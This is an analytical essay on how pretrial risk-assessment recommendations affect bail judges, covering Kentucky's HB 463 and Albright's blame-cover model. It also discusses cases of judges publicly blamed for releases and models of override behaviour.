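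*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the same trial, reduces the decision to signature bond or cash bail and compares the decisions of the judge alone and the judge with the PSA against the PSA's recommendations. Judges sometimes disagreed with the recommendation whether or not they had seen it, and agreed with it in many cases where they had not. Imai and colleagues found that in both groups judges were harsher with defendants who had higher scores, because the judge and the tool both used criminal records.

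That overlap affects how to read any override rate. A judge who does what the printout recommends may be following it, or he may have planned to do the same thing anyway. The printout may also have moved a judge who departs from it part of the way toward its recommendation, for example from a $5,000 bail to a $500 one. We can measure how often judges would have agreed with the tool without seeing its recommendation only from cases in which they had no printout, and few places have such cases.

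A small effect in Dane County also doesn't imply a small effect elsewhere, since some judges respond to a score more than others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this problem with the trial's data. It replaces the real decisions with those of simulated judges who vary in how readily they respond to the tool, and examines how the estimated effect changes.

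### How the cut-off sets the direction of overrides

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, whom a tool ranks by risk and divides into five groups of 20. The judge ignores the tool. From the safest group to the riskiest, she grants non-financial release to 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 defendants, 50 in all. The table shows how many overrides she appears to make at different cut-offs, if officials recommend non-financial release below the cut-off and something stricter above it.

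| Defendants recommended for non-financial release | Harsher overrides | Lenient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 32 |
| 40 | 8 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 8 |
| 80 | 32 | 2 |

The judge makes the same decisions in all four rows, but she looks unwilling to be strict when the cut-off is 20 and afraid to release anyone when it is 80.

The arithmetic holds for any judge. Everyone recommended for leniency either receives it or becomes a harsher override. Everyone who receives leniency was either recommended for it or is a lenient override. The cases of agreement appear in both totals and cancel out, which leaves:

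harsher overrides − lenient overrides = number recommended for leniency − number granted leniency

In the last row, 80 minus 50 and 32 minus 2 both equal 30. The balance between the two kinds of override therefore depends only on how lenient the policy is compared with the judge. It does not show why the judge departed in any particular case.

Kentucky recommended leniency for about 90% of defendants, so harsher overrides were certain to far outnumber lenient ones unless judges changed their practice almost completely. If the cut-off had matched existing practice, the same decisions would have produced about as many lenient overrides as harsh ones. Kentucky also made no recommendation for high risk defendants, so lenient decisions about them could not count as overrides. In the example, this would remove the two lenient overrides in the last row and leave the judge with 32 overrides, all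 harsher.

Virginia's diversion tool is also one-sided, because it makes no recommendation for defendants who score above the cut-off. If the guidelines' jail or prison sentence is treated as the recommendation for those defendants, judges depart from 56% of the lenient recommendations and 16% of the harsh ones. This gap is weak evidence that judges resist lenient advice in particular, because a judge who rarely diverts people will show a similar pattern even if he has no idea what the advice was. For example, a judge who never opened the worksheet and diverted one defendant in four at random would refuse 75% of the lenient recommendations and depart from 25% of the harsh ones.

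Virginia's other sentencing tool, used for sex offenders, works in the opposite direction. A high score raises the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowers the range. A judge who doesn't use the extra room is making at most a weak lenient departure, because the higher maximum permits a longer sentence but does not recommend one. Defendants who scored just above the lowest of the three cut-offs received sentences about 34% longer than those who scored just below it. The 2019 paper found that sentences for rape nevertheless fell overall, by about 24%, after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac's *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* reports the same split between offenses, with a sharp rise for sexual assault and a fall for rape. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a high score as a reason for leniency,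 though the tool never recommended it.

Local policy makes comparisons between PSA counties just as difficult. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes how courts, prosecutors and public defenders together fill in the local matrix, which runs from green (the least restrictive recommendation) to red (the most restrictive). If a county with cautious prosecutors marks more of the matrix red, its judges will make more lenient overrides and fewer harsh ones, even if they treat defendants the same way as judges in a neighboring county.

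### What would show a real asymmetry

If fear of blame influences judges, they should override the tool more often to be harsher than to be lenient. More specifically, a recommendation to release should change their decisions less than a recommendation to detain when the defendants are equally risky. Testing this requires comparing similar defendants, some with a lenient recommendation, some with a strict one and some with none.

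Suppose judges who see no recommendation release 50 of every 100 borderline defendants. If a lenient recommendation raises that to 55 and a strict one lowers it to 35, the strict recommendation has had three times the effect, which is a real asymmetry. If the figures are 60 and 40, judges have responded equally to both. They would still have overridden 40 of every 100 recommendations of each kind, and a newspaper could fairly report that as widespread defiance of the tool.

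None of the places above provides all three groups. Virginia's cut-off allows a close comparison between defendants with and without a diversion recommendation, but the 6-point gap could come from leniency towards those with the recommendation, harshness towards those without it, or both. Dane County has cases with no recommendation, which Virginia lacks after 2002, but its defendants with strict recommendations had higher risk scores than those with lenient ones. Any difference in how judges responded to the two kinds of recommendation could therefore be due to the difference in risk.

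Researchers could fill the gap by studying changes in local policy. When a county redraws its matrix, defendants with the same scores start to receive a different recommendation, and researchers could compare how judges treat them before and after. Studying both counties that made a recommendation more lenient and counties that made one stricter would show how far judges follow each kind of advice. The records would need to include the scores, the recommendation in force at the time of the decision, the bail amount and whether the defendant was released.

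## What happens to judges when a released defendant commits a crime

The fear-of-blame explanation depends on what happens to judges after a defendant they released commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac call it a common belief that voters punish judges for such releases but may not notice a needless detention. Individual cases partly support this belief. Judges do get blamed by name, sometimes nationally, but few seem to lose their jobs.

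### Why release errors are easier to see

Suppose a judge jails ten defendants, each of whom has a one in ten chance of committing a crime if released. On average, nine of them would have committed no crime, but nobody can tell which nine. If the judge releases all ten instead, one of them commits a crime on average. Anyone can then find out who he is, whom he hurt and which judge released him, while the other nine get no news coverage.

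Court procedure makes detention errors harder still to spot. Baughman (2023), in *Taming Dangerousness*, points out that judges might not put detention decisions in writing, that defendants may have no lawyer, and that a case may end before a court can hear an appeal. She describes Bethany Edmond, a homeless woman whom police arrested for three misdemeanours. Edmond had 36 cents and could not pay a $1,500 bond. She slept on the jail floor, lost access to vital medication and was separated from her young children. Her story became public because lawyers included it in a 2020 filing when they asked a federal court in Tennessee for an order covering a whole class of defendants. Even so, Edmond can't prove that she would have come back to court.

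### The Willie Horton case

American politicians still use the name Willie Horton as shorthand for the danger of releasing someone. William Horton was serving life without parole in Massachusetts for the 1974 robbery and murder of a 17-year-old petrol station worker. The state's furlough programme let some prisoners out for short visits home, and Horton had come back from nine earlier releases. In June 1986 he did not return from a weekend furlough. In April 1987, in Maryland, he raped a woman and stabbed her fiancé.

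Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, was the Democratic candidate for president in 1988. The programme had begun under a Republican governor in 1972, but in 1976 Dukakis refused to sign a bill that would have excluded prisoners serving life. His opponent, George H. W. Bush, repeatedly brought up Horton in speeches, and an outside group ran a television advertisement, "Weekend Passes", that showed Horton's police photograph. Horton is Black, and Jesse Jackson accused the advertisement's makers of playing on white voters' fears. Dukakis lost, and people in both parties later agreed that the advertisement had badly damaged him, though that doesn't establish that it decided the election.

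Prison officials approved Horton's furloughs years after a court had convicted him, so the case involved no bail, judge's release decision or algorithm. It still shows how much more the public hears about failures than successes. In 1987, Massachusetts furloughed 1,161 prisoners and recorded five escapes, a rate of 0.43%. The Lawrence Eagle-Tribune, a local newspaper, ran 175 stories about the programme and won a Pulitzer Prize. The case also hurt the governor politically, although he was several levels above the officials who had let Horton out. That risk gives governors and legislators their own reasons to care about whom judges release.

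### How blame reaches a judge

A victim's family can almost never win damages from the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that judges are immune from suits for damages over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless they acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Setting bail is an ordinary judicial act. The same immunity protects a judge who jails a defendant for no good reason, so the risk of being sued can't explain why judges would fear wrongly releasing someone more than wrongly jailing them. Any such difference would have to come from threats to the judge's career and reputation.

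Voters are one such threat. Stevenson and Doleac count 29 states that elect their trial judges and two, including Virginia, whose legislatures appoint and reappoint them. Almost all state judges must be reelected or reappointed at regular intervals, whereas federal judges have life tenure. An election opponent can build an advertisement around one released defendant and one victim much more easily than around a man who spent two months in jail and might have behaved well if released.

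These counts are an incomplete guide to bail, because the official who makes the first decision often sits below the main trial court. In Kentucky, that official is a district judge. District judges run in nonpartisan elections, as circuit judges do, but the state constitution gives them four-year terms instead of eight, so they face voters twice as often. In North Carolina, magistrates set release conditions soon after arrest. A senior judge appoints them, so they don't face voters at all.

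Formal discipline is slower and usually requires more than one bad outcome. The New Mexico Supreme Court removed a magistrate judge in February 2026, sixteen months after his suspension. According to New Mexico Political Report's *Supreme Court removes New Mexico judge from the bench* (2026), he had routinely dismissed criminal cases because he wrongly believed that the state had no jurisdiction, and he told superiors who cautioned him that their instructions were "unwarranted". He had also issued four unauthorised subpoenas to police officers. A judge who lawfully releases a defendant on the facts available at the time has not committed this kind of misconduct, even if the defendant later kills someone.

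The press can act much faster. WCPO's *One decision, made in minutes*, a 2026 report from Cincinnati, grew partly out of requests from viewers, including one to find out whether judges were giving people arrested with guns a "typical low bond". WCPO named a municipal court judge who had released two men without payment the morning after police accused them of bringing stolen guns to an area near the football stadium. One of the men was already serving a community sentence for a gun conviction. The station contacted the judge several times for an explanation, and he declined to comment. The prosecutor's office would not say whether it had asked for money bail. The judge therefore faced public questions alone, before anyone knew whether either man would miss court or commit a new crime.

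### Charlotte, 2025

In January 2025, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested Decarlos Brown for misusing 911. He had called officers to report "man-made" materials in his body. Magistrate Teresa Stokes released him on a written promise to return to court. On August 22, a man fatally stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, on the city's light rail, and prosecutors charged Brown with murder.

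Ten Republican members of Congress wrote to the district's chief judge asking for proceedings to remove Stokes (The Washington Times, 2025). They accused her of "willful failure" to perform her duties and of causing "wholly preventable harm". They cited Brown's record of at least 14 arrests since 2011 and five years in prison for robbery with a dangerous weapon. People on social media went through Stokes's career and noticed that she was not a lawyer, though more than 80% of the state's magistrates have no law degree.

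Neither the newspaper nor the letter it quotes mentions a risk score, so the case can't show whether a recommendation would have protected her. But her decision had some official support. The *2010 BailPolicy* (2010), a North Carolina policy for officials who set bail, presumed release on the least restrictive terms that would ensure the defendant's appearance in court and public safety, and it listed a written promise among the options. The policy may have changed by 2025, but written promises were still lawful, and Brown was facing a nonviolent misdemeanour charge.

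A stricter decision in January probably would not have prevented a killing in August either. The charge was a Class 1 misdemeanour, for which North Carolina's maximum sentence is 120 days, so a sentence that began in January would have ended by early summer. A longer wait for trial or a referral for psychiatric treatment might have changed what happened, but the members of Congress did not have to show that. They only had to point out that the defendant had been released and that the killing followed.

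The wider court system came under attack too. At a congressional hearing in Charlotte on September 29, a police officer testified that the magistrate system "has no idea what they are doing", according to Carolina Journal's *Hearing in Zarutska killing officially bumped back to October*. The state enacted Iryna's Law four days later, six weeks after the killing.

The law abolished the written promise as a form of release and created a presumption against releasing people charged with violent offences. According to *H307* (2025), the North Carolina General Assembly's official summary, the chief justice can now suspend magistrates, and failing to write findings required by statute is a ground for suspension or, if repeated, removal. Bromell (2025), in *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release*, explains that an official must write such findings when releasing a defendant charged with a violent offence.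 The summary lists no matching duty for decisions to keep someone in jail. Magistrates therefore have a new reason to refuse release, since a refusal carries less risk of a paperwork failure that could lead to removal.

What happened to Stokes is less clear. An April 2026 Carolina Journal article identifies her as the magistrate who released Brown but does not report that she was removed. The political response to the release was complete long before any court could decide whether Brown was guilty. He has not stood trial. A federal judge found him incompetent to do so in June 2026 and ordered treatment, according to WSOC TV's *DeCarlos Brown deemed incompetent to stand trial in Iryna Zarutska murder case* (2026).

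By then, Roy Cooper was also being blamed, although he had nothing to do with the January decision. Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina, was running for the US Senate in 2026. In February, Fox News reported that Brown's name was on a list of 3,500 prisoners whom Cooper's administration had agreed to release early during the pandemic. Cooper's Republican opponent, Michael Whatley, said that Zarutska's "blood is on his hands". WSOC TV's *Man charged in fatal light rail stabbing was on early release list* (2026) reports that the state prison agency disputed that the agreement had led to Brown's release. The agency said that he had left prison in September 2020 after serving his mandatory minimum, five months before the agreement existed, and that officials had counted him towards the total afterwards.

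Cooper's spokesperson called the accusation a lie and cited the stricter bail policy Cooper signed as governor. President Trump told the story of Willie Horton while attacking Cooper at a rally.

### Who else takes the blame

Judges don't make release decisions alone, and critics can also blame the prosecutor, the legislature, the governor or the designers of a risk tool.

In November 2021, Darrell Brooks drove a car through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and killed six people. Earlier that month he had posted $1,000 bail in neighbouring Milwaukee County, an amount that a prosecutor had requested and a court commissioner had agreed to. Much of the criticism went to the district attorney, John Chisholm, whose office called its own request "inappropriately low". Chisholm later said that the prosecutor, who had a heavy caseload, did not have access to Brooks's risk assessment. Critics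 asked the governor to remove Chisholm, but the governor declined.

This case counts against the idea that a judge can protect himself by demanding a small sum. The officials had asked for money and Brooks had paid it, but the scandal was about how low the amount was. A Kentucky judge who sets bail at $250 to protect himself may get very little protection.

The clearest example of a tool being blamed comes from New Jersey. Christian Rodgers was shot dead in 2017, days after a court that used the PSA had released the man accused of killing him. His mother sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the tool, under the state's product liability law. She lost in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), when a federal appeals court agreed with the trial court that the PSA was not a "product" under that law. Albright suggests that when a recommended decision turns out badly, some of the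 blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The mother's lawsuit did blame the designer, though the foundation paid no damages. Judicial immunity may also have influenced her choice of whom to sue.

In 2026, a judge in Contra Costa County, California, released a man accused of several burglaries, a day after his arrest for allegedly breaking the terms of his home detention. The next afternoon, prosecutors say, he stabbed a 68-year-old man to death during an attempted break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Judge Frees Illegal Migrant on Pretrial Release* doesn't name the judge. The federal Department of Homeland Security blamed local governments that refuse to cooperate with immigration enforcement, and the governor's office answered that federal agents should do their own job. Their dispute was about immigration enforcement, so neither side paid much attention to the judge.

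On November 19, 2026, Manhattan prosecutors asked for $3,000 cash bail or a $9,000 bond for a man in a theft case. They cited 38 earlier arrests, five pending cases and a history of missing court. The judge worried that he might "fall through the cracks" and sent him to an alternative-to-jail programme. The next day, according to prosecutors, he broke into an apartment building in Chinatown and killed a 62-year-old woman. Nicole Malliotakis, a member of Congress, called the decision "reckless" and told the judge to resign. These details come from Front Page Detective's *'She needs to take responsibility'*, which relies on the New York Post and mentions no risk tool. The court administration declined to comment on the ruling, so it did not publicly defend the judge's reasoning.

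Malliotakis also asked the state to let judges consider how dangerous a defendant is when they set bail. New York law did not allow that at the time, so the judge faced demands to resign over a danger she was not supposed to weigh. The defendant's record of missed court dates was a proper reason for bail, and a fair critic could say she gave it too little weight. But nobody would have asked her to resign if he had only missed court again.

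### How often judges lose their jobs

None of the reports on these cases mentions a judge or magistrate losing office, although the Manhattan report appeared only days after the killing. In a 2023 Alabama case that involved sentencing rather than bail, a judge approved a plea deal for a man whom prosecutors later charged in connection with 18 deaths. IBTimes UK's *Judge Who Freed Suspect Later Linked to 18 Deaths Condemns Law* reports that the judge was still on the bench in late 2026 and was publicly criticising a law that widens the grounds for jailing people before trial. Alabama's voters had just approved an expansion of that law, so the lasting consequences fell on future defendants, as in North Carolina.

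Judges sometimes lose their jobs for leniency. In 2018, voters in Santa Clara County, California, recalled Judge Aaron Persky after he sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault. The case involved sentencing rather than pretrial release, and it led to the first successful recall of a California judge since 1932.

All these cases are famous because people were outraged, so they are a poor guide to what usually follows a release error. Most errors are missed court dates or minor arrests. At Kentucky's 2018 rate of new charges, about 11%, a judge who released 500 people a year would have about 55 release errors, not counting missed court dates. Judges could not stay in office for long if each error carried a serious risk of dismissal. The threat to a judge's job comes from the rare case that combines a violent crime, a sympathetic victim and a defendant whose record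 looks alarming in hindsight.

Judges may have reason to fear a risky release even if few judges are dismissed. If they avoid such releases because they expect punishment, few of them will be punished. A judge can also suffer a good deal without losing office, as Stokes did when strangers examined her education and her other jobs. But dismissals would also be rare if judges overestimated the danger or rarely thought about it. Stories about individual judges aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

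### Are judges punished for needless detention?

The best-known punishments of judges in connection with detention involved corruption. Two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, went to federal prison over payments linked to private juvenile detention centres, to which one of them had sent many children for minor offences. Without the payments, he would not have faced a criminal case for sending the same children there because he sincerely overestimated the risk they posed. The New Mexico commission's complaints also included harm to a defendant, whom the magistrate had tried and sentenced without a lawyer present, but that was a breach of procedure rather than a bad prediction.

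Courts also face criticism for needless detention, as in the Harris County lawsuit and the study of Kentucky's 50th Circuit Court. Critics usually object to a whole court's practice, cite figures covering many defendants, and call for a change in the rules. Their complaints can embarrass a court, and a federal judge can order it to change. But the complaints rarely lead to calls for one judge to resign over one defendant, because critics can show a pattern without identifying which detainees would have returned to court if released.

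## How fear of blame changes the decision, and how a recommendation gives cover

If wrongly releasing a defendant can damage a judge's career and wrongly detaining one almost never does, she has a reason to require money bail even from defendants who pose little risk. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, expressed this reasoning as a formula. It shows how a recommendation could change a judge's decision without giving her new information about the defendant.

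### The judge's rule

Albright assumes that a judge considers only the harm to her own reputation. When the judge releases a defendant without requiring money, her reputation suffers only if he commits pretrial misconduct. The expected harm is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the harm from being blamed for it.

When the judge sets money bail, the defendant may stay in jail because he can't pay. She loses something in that case too, because nobody can confirm that the harsh decision was right. Albright assumes that she loses nothing if he pays and goes home, since she has nothing to answer for if he behaves and her caution looks justified if he commits a crime. Her expected loss from setting money bail is therefore the chance that he is detained multiplied by her loss from detaining him.

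Let *p* be the chance of misconduct, *B* the cost of the blame, *d* the chance that money bail leaves the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of detaining him. She sets money bail when

p × B > d × D

Dividing both sides by *B* gives the level of risk above which she demands money:

p > (d × D) / B

Suppose a judge thinks half of the defendants she sets bail for will fail to pay, so *d* is 0.5. She considers being blamed for a release error ten times as bad as detaining someone. She therefore sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 0.5 × 1/10, or 5%. The table shows what happens if a lenient recommendation halves the blame or a harsh one doubles it.

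| Recommendation | Cost of blame, relative to detention | Judge sets money bail above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% |
| Release without money | 5 | 10% |
| Money bail or detention | 20 | 2.5% |

The judge requires a defendant with a 7% risk to post money if there is no recommendation, but releases him without payment if the recommendation is lenient. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases.

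*D* is the burden that detention places on the judge, which can be much smaller than the burden on the defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Those 83 days affect the formula only to the extent that they burdened the judge.

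The formula treats all misconduct alike, although judges probably don't. About a fifth of the defendants released in Kentucky in 2018 missed court, so a judge who required money bail whenever the risk of any misconduct exceeded 5% would require it from nearly everyone. Few people blame a judge for a missed court date, so it makes more sense to read *p* as the chance of a crime serious enough to embarrass her.

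Small bail amounts also make sense under this rule. If a defendant has a 98% chance of paying, *d* is 0.02, and the judge in the example requires money bail whenever the risk is above 0.2%. Bail of $250 then protects her against blame, with little chance that the defendant will stay in jail for not paying.

### How a recommendation shares the blame

A recommendation gives a judge cover when she expects that following it will reduce her blame for a bad outcome. In Kentucky, the legislature wrote the recommendation, and Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In the formula, cover lowers *B* and leaves *p* unchanged.

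Albright's evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. She cites a report in The Appeal, a news site, about New York City judges who often said in court that the law left them no choice about a release. These judges were clearly shifting the blame, but to a rule they had to obey. A Kentucky judge was free to refuse the recommendation, and an election opponent could ask why the judge hadn't refused it. A recommendation should therefore give a judge less cover than a binding rule.

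A harsh recommendation can have the reverse effect, because a judge who releases someone against it has to defend her decision alone. Albright points to the Waukesha case, in which critics complained that the low bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to ignore an algorithm's warning about a patient: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". Bail judges facing reelection seem to feel the same pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election.

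### Albright's test in Kentucky

In most places, officials introduce risk scores and recommendations together, so nobody can tell which of them changed judges' decisions. Kentucky judges already had access to risk levels in June 2011, when HB 463 added a recommendation of non-financial release for low and moderate risk defendants. The law recommended nothing for high risk defendants. If recommendations affect decisions only by informing judges about risk, this one should have had no effect. If they give judges cover from blame, judges should have granted non-financial release more often to low and moderate risk defendants, and about as often as before to high risk defendants.

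Albright studied first bail decisions by district judges from March 18, 2011, to June 30, 2013, while the scoring stayed the same. HB 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This could have changed the mix of people in jail, so she left out the affected offences. The court records included risk levels but not points, so she calculated each defendant's points from the answers to the twelve questions. She reports about 131,000 cases, but her regression results list 142,466.

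Albright's main comparison uses high risk defendants as a control group. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone in June 2011 should have affected this group too, so subtracting its change from the other defendants' change removes that effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the two groups having followed similar trends before the law. Albright found no sign that their trends differed, but she had less than three months of earlier data to check.

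Before HB 463, judges granted non-financial release to 31% of low and moderate risk defendants. The law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points (16 in the regression results), an increase of roughly half. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. For defendants who scored 0, it started at 60% and rose 14.8 percentage points, while for those who scored 13, it started at 18% and rose 10.1.

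High risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points was rated moderate risk and got the recommendation, while one with 14 was rated high risk and did not, though their predicted risks were nearly the same. After the law, judges granted non-financial release 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it.

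The recommendation can't account for all of that gap, because a gap of 6.5 percentage points existed before the recommendation did. Both before and after the law, judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Albright therefore subtracted the earlier gap from the later one, which left 6.2 percentage points. That is an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who got non-financial release.

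### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

HB 463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing the risk level before then, part of the 6.2 points could be due to the level rather than the recommendation.

Albright examined the cut-off between low and moderate risk to find out how often judges had used the risk levels. The recommendation under the law was the same for both groups, so any gap in judges' decisions at the cut-off comes from the labels.

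| Cut-off | Gap in non-financial release before HB 463 | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Before the law required judges to use the levels, the gap at the low cut-off was 80% as large as it was afterward. Albright infers that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the law introduced the label and the recommendation together.

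She then worked out how much the label could have contributed at the higher cut-off. If the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points came from the 80% of cases in which judges used the levels, the label's full effect was 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.6 points, from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation alone therefore raised non-financial release by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the cut-off.

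The real uncertainty is wider than that range, which covers uncertainty about how much the label mattered but not error in the gaps in the table. The earlier gaps come from less than three months of cases, and Albright notes that her estimate of the earlier gap at the higher cut-off is much noisier than the later one. She also has to assume that judges used the levels equally often at both cut-offs, and that judges who had ignored the levels would respond as the others did.

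Another check needs fewer assumptions. In about 7% of the cases, the charge was a misdemeanour and the defendant had no risk points. The law raised non-financial release for this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low risk, so hearing the label should explain little of the increase.

Before the law, judges refused non-financial release to a third of people with no risk factors who faced minor charges. Fear of a new crime seems unlikely to explain most of those refusals, unless the judge was setting bail at an amount she knew the defendant could pay.

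### Other explanations for the same result

Albright's test is good evidence that the recommendation affected judges' decisions beyond the effect of the prediction itself. It is much weaker evidence that the recommendation worked by reducing judges' fear of blame, because anything else that made judges more willing to do as the law recommends would produce the same pattern.

Judges may have changed their decisions because they respect the legislature. HB 463 was a statute, and a judge who thinks elected lawmakers should set bail policy would follow it even if nobody criticised her. She would change her decisions for low and moderate risk defendants, including the obviously safe ones, but not for high risk defendants, which is the same pattern Albright found.

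The effort of giving a reason could have the same effect. Suppose the invented judge minds overriding the recommendation half as much as detaining someone. Money bail now has a weight of 0.5 for the chance of detention plus 0.5 for the override, and blame for a release error still has a weight of 10. She therefore sets money bail when the risk is above 10%. That is the same threshold as when a recommendation halves the blame, so we can't tell from her decisions alone which of the two happened. A phrase such as "flight risk" takes little effort to say, but a judge may dislike going on record against a statute, however short the explanation.

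Anchoring is another possibility. People often stay close to a number or an option they have just been given, even when they have reasons to move away from it. A judge who hears "release without money" at the start of a short phone call may treat that as the normal outcome and look for reasons to depart from it.

The recommendation may also have told judges something about defendants' risk, because Kentucky's risk levels came without probabilities. When the legislature recommended release for moderate risk defendants, a judge might have concluded that their risk was lower than she had thought. Albright's formula leaves this out by assuming that judges had already learned everything they could from the levels. The result for people with no points makes it less likely that information explains the whole effect, since judges had little to learn about their risk.

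Albright's claims have become more cautious. Albright put the effect for marginal cases at 50% in the March 2024 version and 40% in the November 2024 version, and described the results in both abstracts as consistent with "reputational cover". The April 2025 version gives 30–40% and refers to reduced liability. In an apparently newer abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright keeps 30–40% but says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions" (Albright also mentions preferences). This wording covers blame, but also respect for the law and the trouble of giving a reason. In December 2025, Albright listed the paper as under revision for *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

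Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing judges who get the same recommendation but face different amounts of blame. If judges respond to a lenient recommendation because it gives them cover, it should have a larger effect on those with more to fear. There is no obvious reason to expect that difference if they respond out of respect for the law.

### What if money bail doesn't protect the judge?

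Albright assumes that nobody blames a judge who set money bail, but the Waukesha case shows that people sometimes do. The assumption also fits poorly with the effects of HB 463. Stevenson's figures imply that about nine of every 13 additional non-financial releases went to people who would have left jail anyway, mostly by paying bail.

If judges could tell that these defendants would pay, *d* was low for this group. At a *d* of 0.1, the invented judge demands money when the risk is above 1% without a recommendation, and above 2% with one. Hardly any defendants would have a risk between 1% and 2%, so the cover from a recommendation should barely have affected this group.

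Now suppose that, without a recommendation, a judge gets half as much blame for a crime after money bail as for a crime after a release without money. The lenient recommendation still halves the blame for releasing someone without money, but it does not reduce the blame for a judge who rejects it. The table compares the thresholds under the two assumptions.

| Chance that money bail leads to detention | Blame if a defendant who paid commits a crime | Threshold without a recommendation | Threshold with a lenient recommendation |
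|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | Half | 6.7% | 20% |
| 10% | None | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | Half | 1.8% | 20% |

The recommendation now has its largest effect on defendants who are likely to pay bail. With it in place, the judge faces the same blame for a defendant's crime whether or not she demanded money, so money bail helps her only if it keeps the defendant in jail. She therefore gains little by demanding $250 from a defendant who will pay it and be released.

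Albright's prediction therefore holds without the assumption, and it fits Kentucky better. Still, this only weakly supports cover over the other explanations. The trouble of overriding would also raise the threshold for defendants who are likely to pay, from 1% to 6% in the third row. Judges may also have been poor at guessing who could pay, in which case they had no reason to treat these defendants differently.

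### Why so many overrides remained

A recommendation reduces the blame judges face but doesn't remove it, so it changes the decision only for defendants whose risk lies between the old threshold and the new one. This could explain why Kentucky's judges still refused non-financial release to 43% of low risk and 69% of moderate risk defendants after HB 463.

Suppose the invented judge sees 100 defendants, all recommended for non-financial release. Thirty have a risk below 5%, 15 have a risk between 5% and 10%, and 55 have a higher risk. Without the recommendation, she grants non-financial release only to the 30 with the lowest risk. With it, she also grants it to the next 15, which is a 50% increase. That increase is close to what Albright found in Kentucky, and the judge still overrides the recommendation in the other 55 cases.

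She would release a defendant with a 25% risk only if the recommendation cut the penalty from blame from 10 to 2. A suggestion that she can reject in a few words is unlikely to protect her that well. So a recommendation can have a large effect on a judge who still overrides it often.

Some overrides may have nothing to do with blame. A recommendation that offers cover will not change the mind of a judge who thinks money bail is the proper way to bring people back to court.

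The breadth of the recommendation may also have weakened it. Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, argue that when designers alter predictions to promote a policy, the predictions become less informative and decision-makers may ignore them. Kentucky did not alter its risk levels, so judges could still use those. But it recommended release without money for about 90% of defendants, so the recommendation gave judges little information about each defendant. Cowgill and Stevenson also see limits to altering predictions when the problem is what decision-makers want rather than what they know, and a judge's wish to avoid blame is a problem of that kind.

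### Recommendations as a penalty for disagreeing

In Albright's model, a lenient recommendation reduces the penalty a judge faces for being wrong after following it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) instead models an added penalty for being wrong after rejecting a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that this penalty could come from audits, public backlash, or a tendency to feel losses more keenly when they are measured against a recommended choice.

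In the model, a judge without a recommendation detains a defendant when the risk exceeds the loss from a detention error divided by the combined loss from both errors. If the loss is 9 for a release error and 1 for a detention error, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the tool recommends detention and the judge expects an extra loss of 10 for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%.

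When the recommendation is to release, the judge instead faces the extra penalty if she detains someone who would have behaved. If that penalty is 1, the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%. But the public can't see this error, so it can hardly punish her for it. If blame is the only source of the extra penalty, a recommendation to detain should affect judges much more than a recommendation to release. Kentucky's judges did respond to a lenient recommendation, so either it gave them the kind of cover Albright describes or they had a reason to follow it that did not depend on blame.

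McLaughlin and Spiess worry that judges will follow recommendations too closely. A judge may learn in court that a defendant's sister will drive him to every hearing, which is information the tool doesn't have. If the judge is afraid to contradict the tool, she won't act on that information.

McLaughlin and Spiess give an example of how much this fear can worsen decisions. The judge and the tool each see a separate number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant commits misconduct if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention when its number is above one half. If each release error counts as three detention errors, the judge's errors total about 375 per 1,000 defendants when she decides alone, 188 when she has the recommendation and no fear of contradicting it, and 219 when she is so afraid that she never releases anyone against a recommendation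 to detain. Fear removes about a sixth of the recommendation's benefit in this example, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings a recommendation can leave decisions worse than no recommendation at all.

They propose that designers make the tool recommend detention less often if judges are too reluctant to override that recommendation. The tool could also give no recommendation in borderline cases, where its advice adds least. The judge would then have to use her own knowledge and would have no recommendation to contradict.

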